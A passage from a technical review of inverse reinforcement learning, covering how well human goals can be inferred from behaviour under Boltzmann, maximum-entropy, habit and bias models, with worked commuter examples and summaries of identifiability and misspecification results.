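Here f(route) is the route's list of counts, θ is the list of weights, and the sum covers all the routes under consideration. The rationality parameter is now included in the weights. To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess and compares the model's average counts with the drivers'. If the drivers average five miles of interstate and the model averages four, the algorithm raises the weight on interstate driving. It repeats this process until the averages match. The resulting weights also make the observed routes as probable as the model allows.

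After training on a fifth of the trips, Ziebart and colleagues predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

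Maximum margin, an earlier method, looks for weights under which the observed routes score clearly higher than every alternative. Maximum entropy did best, but guessing that drivers would take the fastest route was already right for 72% of the distance, so learning the drivers' preferences added about six percentage points.

The last two methods in the table differ in whether they model a person as choosing a whole sequence of actions or one action at a time. Suppose three routes to work are equally good, and the first turn leads either to route 3 or to a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The rule for whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Bayesian IRL applies the Boltzmann rule at each turn, so the first turn is an even choice, and route 3 gets 50% while the others get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues object that the second set of probabilities depends on where the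 road happens to fork, and would change if the same routes were driven in reverse.

The objection is fair, but people may not split equally between the routes either. If routes 1 and 2 differ by only a block, drivers may think of them as one route, and the better forecast would then be 25% for each of them and 50% for the third. The obstacle experiment by Bobu and colleagues, described earlier, gives some support to this.

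A second problem arises when luck affects the outcome. The 2008 method handles chance with an approximation that works only if randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose one road is worth exactly 2 and another is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability, so both are worth 2 on average. The approximation weights each road by the average of the exponentials of its possible values, which is 7.4 for the safe road and 27.8 for the risky one, so it predicts that people will take the risky road 79% of the time. An observer using this method who saw people split evenly would conclude that they dislike the risky road.

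Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by taking account of when information arrives. A driver choosing a road can't yet know whether there will be a jam on it, so the model lets each choice depend only on what the driver has seen so far. The person in this model maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping each choice random:

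E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + H(sₜ) / β)]

H(sₜ) is the entropy of the person's choice in state sₜ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the solution, which in terms of β is

P(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

This is again a Boltzmann rule, and it gives the safe and risky roads 50% each. It differs from the rule in Bayesian IRL because V now accounts for the person's future randomness. With β at 1, a junction with two onward routes worth 2 each has a value of 2.69 rather than 2. The extra 0.69 makes the road to that junction twice as likely as route 3, so each of the three equally good routes again has a probability of one third. The drawback is that the rule makes the odd assumption that people value a junction more when it has an extra exit no better than the first.

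According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), researchers prefer maximum entropy methods to Bayesian IRL in practice because they handle large problems better. Maximum entropy methods return one best-fitting reward function, which takes much less computation than finding a probability for every candidate but doesn't show how many other candidates fit nearly as well. Developers of language models fit a similar rule to people's choices between pairs of answers.

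### What unlimited data leaves open

An observer with an exactly correct human model and unlimited time to watch would learn the commuter's policy perfectly, but still wouldn't know her reward function.

Part of the problem is that journeys, like single decisions, can only be used to infer the product of β and the size of the rewards. Suppose one commuter chooses the better road on 95% of mornings and another does so on 73%. The first may care three times as much about the difference between the roads, or may be three times as careful in choosing (a higher β). More route data would not settle which explanation is right, and the answer matters to a city deciding whose road to repair.

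Another ambiguity is whether a reward comes immediately or later. Suppose the commuter loses 2 in reward by taking the side road, and she takes the main road, with its one-in-five chance of a jam, 73% of the time. With β at 1 and no discounting, her choices fit an average loss of 1 on the main road. Two explanations predict these same choices every morning. She may dislike the main road itself and lose 1 whenever she takes it, or she may not mind the road but lose 5 whenever she is stuck in a jam, which also averages 1 per trip.

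Cao and colleagues prove that this happens in every such problem. An observer can choose any number v(s) for the future reward the person expects from each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those numbers and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + (1/β) log P(a | s)

With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy gives only 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state must add up to 1. It therefore doesn't fully determine the rewards, and 10 numbers, one for each state, can still be chosen freely.

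The formula implies that an observer can find a reward function to fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even the policy of someone who doesn't follow the assumed human model. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the human model is right, unless the observer has an independent reason to restrict the rewards.

Watching the same person in a second environment can greatly help an observer infer their goals. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 50%, a commuter who dislikes jams now expects to lose 2.5 on the main road and will take it 38% of the time. A commuter who dislikes the road itself still loses 1 and will still take it 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount rates, determine the whole reward function up to an added constant, provided they differ in the right ways. If no reward function fits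 the behaviour in both cases, at least one of the observer's assumptions is false.

This result assumes that the rewards are the same in both environments, that the observer knows how each environment works, and that β is known. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards remains undetermined. When the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

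One ambiguity can survive any change to the roads. Suppose a commuter loses 5 on entering a jam, and another loses 5 while sitting in it. Discounting aside, they will make the same choices in every city, because nobody can do one without the other. This is an example of potential shaping, which changes a reward function by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state. Whatever the person gains by entering a state, they give back on leaving it. Cao and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because it assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and the action, and not on where the action leads.

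Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by scaling, by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. In their 2024 paper they note that data from a person who follows the Boltzmann rule or the maximum causal entropy model rule out any other difference. An algorithm with the right model could therefore rank every way of driving to work as the commuter would, even if it was mistaken about which part of the journey the commuter disliked. That mistake could make its choices badly wrong once the roadworks began.

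### Routes that resemble each other

Real human behaviour departs from the Boltzmann rule, and researchers have tried to repair the rule in several ways. Bobu and colleagues' repair deals with options that are nearly the same. They call it LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", and it divides each path's weight by how much company the path has:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (total similarity of the path to all paths, itself included)

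Suppose one path goes left around an obstacle and three near-identical paths go right, all equally good. The left path resembles only itself, so its total similarity is 1. Each path on the right has a total of 3, so its weight is a third of the left path's. LESS therefore gives the left path a probability of 50%, while the Boltzmann rule gives it 25%.

In the obstacle experiment, LESS predicted that 47.5% of people would go left once the extra paths appeared, which was closer to the observed 41% than the Boltzmann rule's 23%. Only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25% to 57%. This range excludes the Boltzmann prediction but is too wide to confirm the LESS one. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the others, which neither model predicted.

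The repair matters for inference because an algorithm using the Boltzmann rule infers too little from some demonstrations and too much from others. If a person takes a path with many similar alternatives, the rule counts each one as something the person could easily have chosen instead, so the choice appears to reveal little. The algorithm infers too much when the path has few similar alternatives.

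Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the test could measure only consistency. The algorithm compares each demonstration with a random sample of other possible paths, and a good method should infer much the same rewards whichever sample it gets. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two methods were about equal with 300 or 1,000.

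When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the result reversed and the Boltzmann rule was more consistent, probably because a few demonstrations with unusual paths dominated its estimate every time. An algorithm can be consistently wrong in this way, so neither result shows which method came closer to what people wanted. LESS also depends on the designer's choice of what makes two paths similar.

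### People who err the same way each time

The other fix accounts for habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A for four days. If the observer already knows that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's mistake as independent of the others.

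Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that people choose a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and then stick to it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In a simplified version with two policies, the main road is worth 2 to the commuter and the side road 1. She has a habit of taking one of them, which she follows on 90% of mornings. The main-road habit is worth an average of 1.9 a morning and the side-road habit 1.1. With β at 1 and only one morning's reward counted, the probability that she has the main-road habit is 69%, and the probability that she takes the side road on the first morning is 35%. If she takes it, the forecast that she will take it again the next morning rises to 74%. After four side-road mornings in a row, the forecast is 90%. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, it would have stayed at 27% throughout.

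The full model covers every possible policy, which is too many to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies in roughly the right proportions. They tested the model's predictions on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann rule predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing the same game, although the only human play it had seen was the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes.

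The comparison slightly understates how well the Boltzmann rule can predict. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models after checking how well simulated players performed, rather than fitting it to the human players. Because the rule guesses at random when β is zero, a fitted β would have predicted the players' data at least as well as random guessing. In addition, most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player does nothing. When the researchers left these out, the Boltzmann rule predicted better, though still not as well as the new model.

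Laidlaw and Dragan also used the new model to train AI partners. These cooked better than partners trained with the Boltzmann rule, but they played only with a simulated person. Partners that could remember the simulated person's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, which is surprising because the model is built around habits.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β vary between states. The model can then represent a commuter who chooses carefully at a familiar junction but carelessly at a confusing one. Like the ordinary rule, though, it can't represent a commuter who habitually takes the worse road.

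In the *Overcooked* test, the researchers knew what the players wanted because the game sets the goal. They left using the model to infer unknown rewards for later work, where it would support much weaker conclusions than the Boltzmann rule. Suppose an observer doesn't know which road the commuter prefers and thinks each is equally likely to be worth 2 to her, with the other worth 1. She then takes the side road four mornings in a row. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that she prefers it rises to 98%. Under the simplified habit model, it rises to 69% and stays there however many more mornings she takes the side road, because the extra trips confirm only that she has the habit. To learn whether the habit is also a mistake, the observer would need a different kind of evidence.

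## Do noise and bias make a person's goals harder to infer?

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about her goals than one who never does. Someone who always chooses the better of two options reveals only which one is better, because she picks A every time, whether it is worth 0.1 more to her than B or 5 more. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, a person picks A 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1 and 99% of the time if it is better by 5, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out how much better A is.

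How strongly people prefer something matters whenever a machine has to trade one thing against another. For example, a city planner who knows only that commuters prefer the main road can't tell whether they would pay a toll to use it.

Noise helps only up to a point, however. Suppose A is better by x, a person chooses it with probability p, and an observer who knows β sees n choices. The observer's typical error in estimating x is then roughly

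1 / (β √(n p(1 − p)))

If x is 1 and the observer sees 100 choices, the error is 0.23 when β is 1 and about 2 when β is 0.1, because at 0.1 the choices are so random that x hardly affects them. The error is lowest, at 0.15, when β is 2.4 and the person picks A 92% of the time. At a β of 10, she would pick B only about once in 22,000 choices, so the observer would almost certainly see 100 As and learn only that x isn't small.

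### Biases as changes to one equation

Systematic biases can be informative too, as Chan and colleagues found by writing eight departures from rationality as changes to the Bellman equation. This equation gives the value of a state to someone who will always choose the best action:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. A rational planner repeats the calculation until the values settle, then takes the best action in each state. The simulated people in the study used the same equation with one part changed.

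| Bias | Change to the equation | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replace the maximum with an average that favours better actions | Makes mistakes, but costly ones less often |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain if n is high |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | Expects good outcomes if ω is positive, bad ones if it is negative |
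| Prospect bias | Use the logarithm of 1 plus the size of each reward, and multiply losses by c | Barely distinguishes large amounts, and fears losses if c is high |
| Extremal bias | Replace the sum of present and future reward with a maximum | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
| Myopic discounting | Lower γ | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic planning | Stop the calculation after h steps | Ignores everything more than h steps away |
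| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide by 1 + kV(s′) instead of using γ | Discounts steeply at first, then gently |

Suppose the main road has a 20% chance of a jam. A commuter with n = 2 has an illusion of control and acts as if the chance were 6%. With n = 0.1, she has the opposite bias and acts as if it were 47%.

Chan and colleagues first tested these biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The researchers gave a simulated person one of these functions, recorded 3, 15 or 30 of the person's actions, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function. The calculation was exact, so approximation error could not explain a poor result. They scored each result by its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability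 assigned to the true reward function.

In these tests, the algorithm was given the exact type and strength of the person's bias. For every bias except prospect bias, there was at least one strength at which the algorithm learned more than it did from a rational person, given enough actions. With 30 actions, it learned the most from an optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by a person with n = 0.1 and then a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10.

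The biases made inference worse at many other strengths, especially extreme ones. The comparison with a rational person also favours the biases, because it uses the best of several versions of each one. The result therefore shows that a bias can help inference, but not that people's actual biases do.

A bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. Consider a small grid of icy squares, where the person sometimes slips sideways. Two squares hold rewards, and a hole carries a large penalty. In one layout, a rational person always takes the long way round the hole to a reward worth 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth anything. The short-sighted person earns less, but an observer who knows about this bias learns something about the value of the nearer reward.

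### A driver who plans too little

Chan and colleagues then simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed only in the weight they gave to keeping up speed. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the driver planned, and again told the algorithm this number.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
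|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

An observer who knew nothing would give each of the four reward functions a probability of 25%, for a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this loss by less than 0.005, because this driver merged between the other cars however much weight its reward function gave to speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged there when the weight was low, but left the road to overtake when it was high enough. The reduction was largest at three steps, where it was almost exactly ln 2, the same as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

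A widely used algorithm that returns a single best-fitting reward function showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means the inferred weights are in the correct proportions, it scored 0.999 at three steps, 0.940 at five and 0.350 at seven.

To explain these results, Chan and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much seeing a person's policy π would reduce uncertainty about the reward function θ:

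I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the entropy before seeing the policy, and H(θ | π) is the average entropy afterwards. A policy can reveal at most H(θ), which is ln 4 for the four drivers.

Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from a rational person's policy, but can identify it exactly from some irrational person's policy. Their proof uses an action that is always best but has a different reward under each reward function. A rational person always takes it, while the irrational person follows a different policy for each reward function. They acknowledge that this irrational person is contrived, so they prove a similar result for ordinary Boltzmann noise. Suppose one action has a reward θ, which can be any positive whole number, and the other has a reward of 0. A rational person always takes the first action, but a Boltzmann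 chooser takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ.

That second proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. With β at 1, someone for whom the action has a reward of 10 will pass it up about once in 22,000 choices, and someone for whom the reward is 11 will do so about once in 60,000. An observer could not tell them apart from any realistic record of their behaviour. Noise therefore reveals a lot about a person's preferences when the options are close in value, but very little when one option is much better.

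### When a wrong model is worse than none

All of these gains depend on knowing the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues ran the algorithm on biased people but had it assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, it would sometimes have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

Evidence can make an observer's beliefs less accurate if the observer misreads it. Suppose a nearby bakery is worth 2 to someone, and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. She is so short-sighted that she goes to the nearby one whatever the distant one is worth. An observer who knows this learns nothing from her visits, so their log loss stays at ln 2, or 0.69. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 expects her to choose the nearby bakery 73% of the time if the distant one is worth 1, but only 12% of the time if it is worth 4. After three visits, this observer is 99.6%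 sure that the distant bakery is worth 1. That is wrong half the time, so the average log loss rises to 2.7, and it would keep rising with more visits.

An approximate model of the bias often avoids this. In many of the simulations, an algorithm given the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it used the wrong kind of short-sightedness, modeling a low discount factor as a limit on planning or the reverse. However, Chan and colleagues note that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the bias.

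The people in these experiments were all simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not assign biases to real people, who have several at once, or know their true rewards. They suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but this would need testing on people who can do so reliably.

### Small errors in the model

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a nearly correct one may not be good enough for inferring a person's goals. They measured a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's extra log loss in predicting a person's actions compared with a model that knows the person's true policy. Their theorem covers any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a human policy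 that is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and makes the recorded actions the most likely ones, but still leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward function.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers give the most reward if the reward parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers do if θ is near 1. An observer who sees the person pick 0.9 infers a high θ. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely as the observer thinks to pick a number within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. The quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the observer's model is almost perfect. Yet a choice of 0.9 is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

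Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the model

The averages are over the data and situations that the person's own behaviour produces. Under this bound, halving the model's error halves the largest expected error in the reward. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. This assumption roughly requires that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further doesn't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

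The bound can be very loose, both for people who rarely err and for people who choose almost at random. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, c is the smallest value of β²p(1 − p) over the differences in value that the observer considers possible. β²p(1 − p) also determined how much an observer could learn from noise. If the options can differ by up to 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 10 when β is 1, but about 440 when β is 10 and about 800 when β is 0.1.

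Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the model's own error when its discount factor for a person is wrong. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the bound is an extra log loss of 320 per action, compared with a total log loss of 0.69 per action from guessing at random.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues found much smaller errors in their experiments than these bounds allow. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning a task. When the model of the person was only slightly wrong, the inferred reward was also only slightly wrong.

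Hong and colleagues then tested real behaviour in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. Ten people from the researchers' academic circle supplied recordings, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity, and when the pad was off to one side they often crashed before reaching it. An observer who assumed the players were skilled could easily mistake where they were trying to go.

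The researchers started with a model of a nearly optimal pilot and gradually mixed in more of the imitation program. As the model grew more like the players, its estimate of the pad's position improved, and a small error in the model never caused a large error in the estimate.

This is encouraging, and unlike studies of real preferences, the game had a known goal to check against. But that goal was a single number, and the researchers tested only models on one path between a skilled pilot and the players. A model could be wrong in many other ways. The program also imitated the ten players as a group, so the test provides little evidence about inferring what one person wants.

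### The case for greater caution

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the human model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. If the model assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless. The Boltzmann model tolerates many errors. It leads to a reward function with the correct optimal policies as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The maximum causal entropy model's tolerance for error is between those of the other two.

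This is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model, which remains standard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) uses it in the first Bayesian IRL method that can learn from raw pixels. But inference with the Boltzmann model still goes wrong when a commuter takes the worse road on most mornings.

Knowing which policies are optimal may also not be enough, because if the best one is unavailable, a machine needs to know which of the others is better. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann model ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is a Boltzmann chooser, though the value assumed for β can be wrong. Errors about the person's discount factor or how the environment works can make even the optimal policies wrong. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward function,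 but they left the question open.

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that even a small error in an observer's model of a person can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what she wants. Suppose an offer is worth −1 to a commuter, so she turns it down. Her discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98. The observer could explain her behaviour by inferring that the offer gives her a reward of −1,000 now and 1,019.4 at the next step, because 0.98 × 1,019.4 − 1,000 is about −1. With her real discount factor, these rewards would make the offer worth about +9, so a machine that used them on her behalf would accept an offer she dislikes. An observer who assumed 0.989 could make much the same mistake with rewards about ten times as large, and the mistake remains possible however small the error in the discount factor.

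Their theorem on small differences in behaviour gives even more reason for pessimism. With β at 1, a commuter takes the main road on 50.25% of mornings if she prefers it by 0.01, and on 49.75% if she prefers the side road by 0.01. In 1,000 mornings, chance alone typically moves the observed share by 1.6 percentage points, so the observer could easily get the preference backwards. Her choices can't show whether that mistake matters, because a commuter who hardly cares which road she takes would produce the same figures as one who cares a great deal but chooses very carelessly.

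### What the two sides dispute

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of straight-line distance to compare reward functions. If one function values two roads at 200 and 100 and another values them at 2 and 1, the functions are 221 apart, although they rank the roads the same way. If one values the roads at 0.01 and 0 and another at 0 and 0.01, they are only 0.014 apart, although their rankings are reversed. The size of an error on this measure therefore may not reflect how serious it is.

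Skalse and Abate compare reward functions with a measure called STARC, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping, and scores the remaining difference from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 only if they rank all policies identically, and at distance 1 if they are exact opposites. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or in the model of the environment can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one.

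They also object to two of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well. The other is strong log-concavity, an assumption they call opaque and largely unexamined by Hong and colleagues. These criticisms are fair, but Hong and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They list better distance measures and ambiguous rewards as future work, describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on their bound when it doesn't apply could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

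Both sides agree that no model of human behavior will ever be perfect, that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and that better models tend to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Chan and colleagues' simulations as evidence that reducing errors in the model reduces errors in the inferred reward.

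Their conclusions differ mainly because Hong and colleagues bound the average error for a person with one particular reward function, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, including strange ones. The reward function with the offer that costs 1,000 and returns 1,019.4 is strange in this way, and few people would believe it describes a commuter's wishes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. But the observer would have to rule them out using outside knowledge about what people want, and could rule out the true reward function by mistake.

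### Overestimating how careful people are

An error in β is the only mistake that doesn't change the Boltzmann model's ranking of policies. If a commuter takes the main road on 73% of mornings and the side road on the rest, the model implies that the main road is worth 1 more to her than the side road if β is 1, but only 0.1 more if β is 10, so she prefers the main road in both cases.

The error matters when the observer compares her preference with something measured separately. If a toll would cost her 0.5, she would gain by paying it in the first case but not in the second. A city that overestimated β would wrongly conclude that the main road wasn't worth the toll to her.

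Overestimating β also makes an observer too confident when the size of the rewards is fixed in advance. In the previous section's example, one option was worth 2 and the other 1, and the person chose A ten times and B eight times. With β at 1, the observer was 88% sure that the person preferred A. With β at 10, the same choices give odds of e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1. The observer treats the two extra As almost as proof because it assumes the person would hardly ever choose the worse option. Underestimating β is safer here. With β at 0.1, the observer is 55% sure, which is too cautious but still lets it learn from further choices.

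Experiments confirm that this error can make an agent perform much worse. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid environments on simulated human feedback, and scored them on a scale where 0 meant random behaviour and 100 nearly optimal behaviour. When the algorithm learned only from a demonstration, assuming too little noise in it lowered the average score from 80 to 15 in one environment and from 95 to 10 in another. Adding comparisons, ratings and emergency stops raised these scores to 38 and 50. Extra feedback compensated much better when the algorithm made the same error about comparisons, with scores of about 90 in both environments. The drops are large, though the averages come from only ten runs with widely varying results.

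*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports tests with real and simulated people. Overestimating people's rationality could make the learned rewards much less accurate. Estimating the rationality parameter β from data for each kind of feedback, rather than using a default, improved learning even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann rule leaves out. No value of β can represent those biases, but a lower one keeps the algorithm from treating every biased choice as deliberate. The study also found that comparisons can reveal more about people's goals than demonstrations when people perform a task very badly.

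### Pedestrians who don't look far ahead

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether modelling people's limited foresight improves IRL on real behaviour. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people take account of all future rewards. The researchers instead trained several policies that shared one reward function but added up its rewards over different numbers of steps, with a learned estimate of the rewards after that. They then let the mixture of policies depend on the situation, since a person may look further ahead on an empty road than beside an oncoming car.

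The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what people did in episodes that it had not trained on.

| Model | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, and letting the amount of foresight vary with the situation improved them further. Direct imitation still predicted best, which is expected because it is trained only to reproduce people's actions.

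The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. For each participant, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the standard model and the new one inferred for every action. The correlation averaged 0.75 for the street and 0.86 for the highway. When they trained the same model twice, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 for the street and 0.83 to 0.88 for the highway, so changing the model of foresight altered the rewards only slightly more than retraining did.

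This result fits Hong and colleagues' optimism better than Skalse and Abate's worst cases, since a sizeable error in the human model seems to have made the inferred goals only slightly less accurate. But the two methods could both be wrong even though they agree, because both assume that a person's choices follow a single fixed reward function with some noise.

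## Can a person's goals and errors be learned together?

Since nobody has a perfect human model, an obvious idea is to learn the model and the goals from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether this can work. They call the human model a planner, meaning the procedure that turns what a person wants into what the person does, with all its skill, biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

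p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to find both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone never settles the answer.

### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose the commuter takes the main road. Each row of this table explains why.

| Her planner | Reward for the main road | Reward for the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 |
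| Takes the main road out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a driver takes the main road instead of a side road. A navigation app built to give her what she wants should recommend the main road if she is rational and the side road if she always takes the worst option. If she is driving out of habit and doesn't care which road she takes, the app can recommend either.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three explanations for any policy, all of which predict the same behaviour. An observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then assume that the person always takes the highest immediate reward. The observer can also reverse the sign of every reward and assume that the person always takes the lowest. Or the observer can set every reward to zero and assume that the person follows the policy regardless of reward.

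Their "no free lunch" theorem is more general: for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the observed policy. The commuter's journeys are therefore compatible with her wanting to be late more than anything else.

Watching someone in a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity about their rewards if we already have a model of how they choose. It doesn't help when that model must be learned too, because in every environment, a person who always takes the worst option according to reversed rewards acts exactly like a rational person with the original rewards.

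This problem arises even when a person is fully predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her policy perfectly, and so can predict every turn she would make, even on roads she has never driven. A commuter who took the main road every morning would be just as hard to interpret as one who kept changing her mind.

### What the ambiguity could cost

A machine's regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved by a person's true rewards and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues on machines that don't know the true rewards. Whatever policy such a machine follows, there is a reward function for which

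regret ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function)

Suppose an app picks one of two roads for the commuter, and each road is worth between −1 and 1 to her. Its regret is greatest, at 2, when it sends her down a road worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An app that always picks the main road risks this maximum. An app that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, half the maximum. If every reward function remains possible after the app has watched her, no rule can guarantee a lower expected regret.

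This is a worst case, and an observer who considers some planners more likely than others can do much better. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the commuter takes the best road, a 5% chance that she takes the worst, and a 5% chance that she has a fixed habit, equally likely to be either road. If the observer starts with no idea which road she prefers, seeing her take the main road once raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 92.5%. A thousand more trips on the main road would not change that figure, because every explanation that fits the first trip also predicts the rest.

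If the observer had thought the best-road and worst-road planners equally likely, the probability would have stayed at 50%. Her driving is evidence of what she wants only because the observer assumed that one planner was more likely than the other.

### Why simplicity is not enough

In science too, many theories can fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description.

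If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. This step takes only a little more code, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table is only a few symbols longer than that program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

Preferring simpler explanations also does not rule out the opposite of a sensible one. Negating both the planner and the rewards in a roughly correct account of the commuter's wants and errors gives an account that is nearly as short and fits her behavior equally well, but reverses everything she wants.

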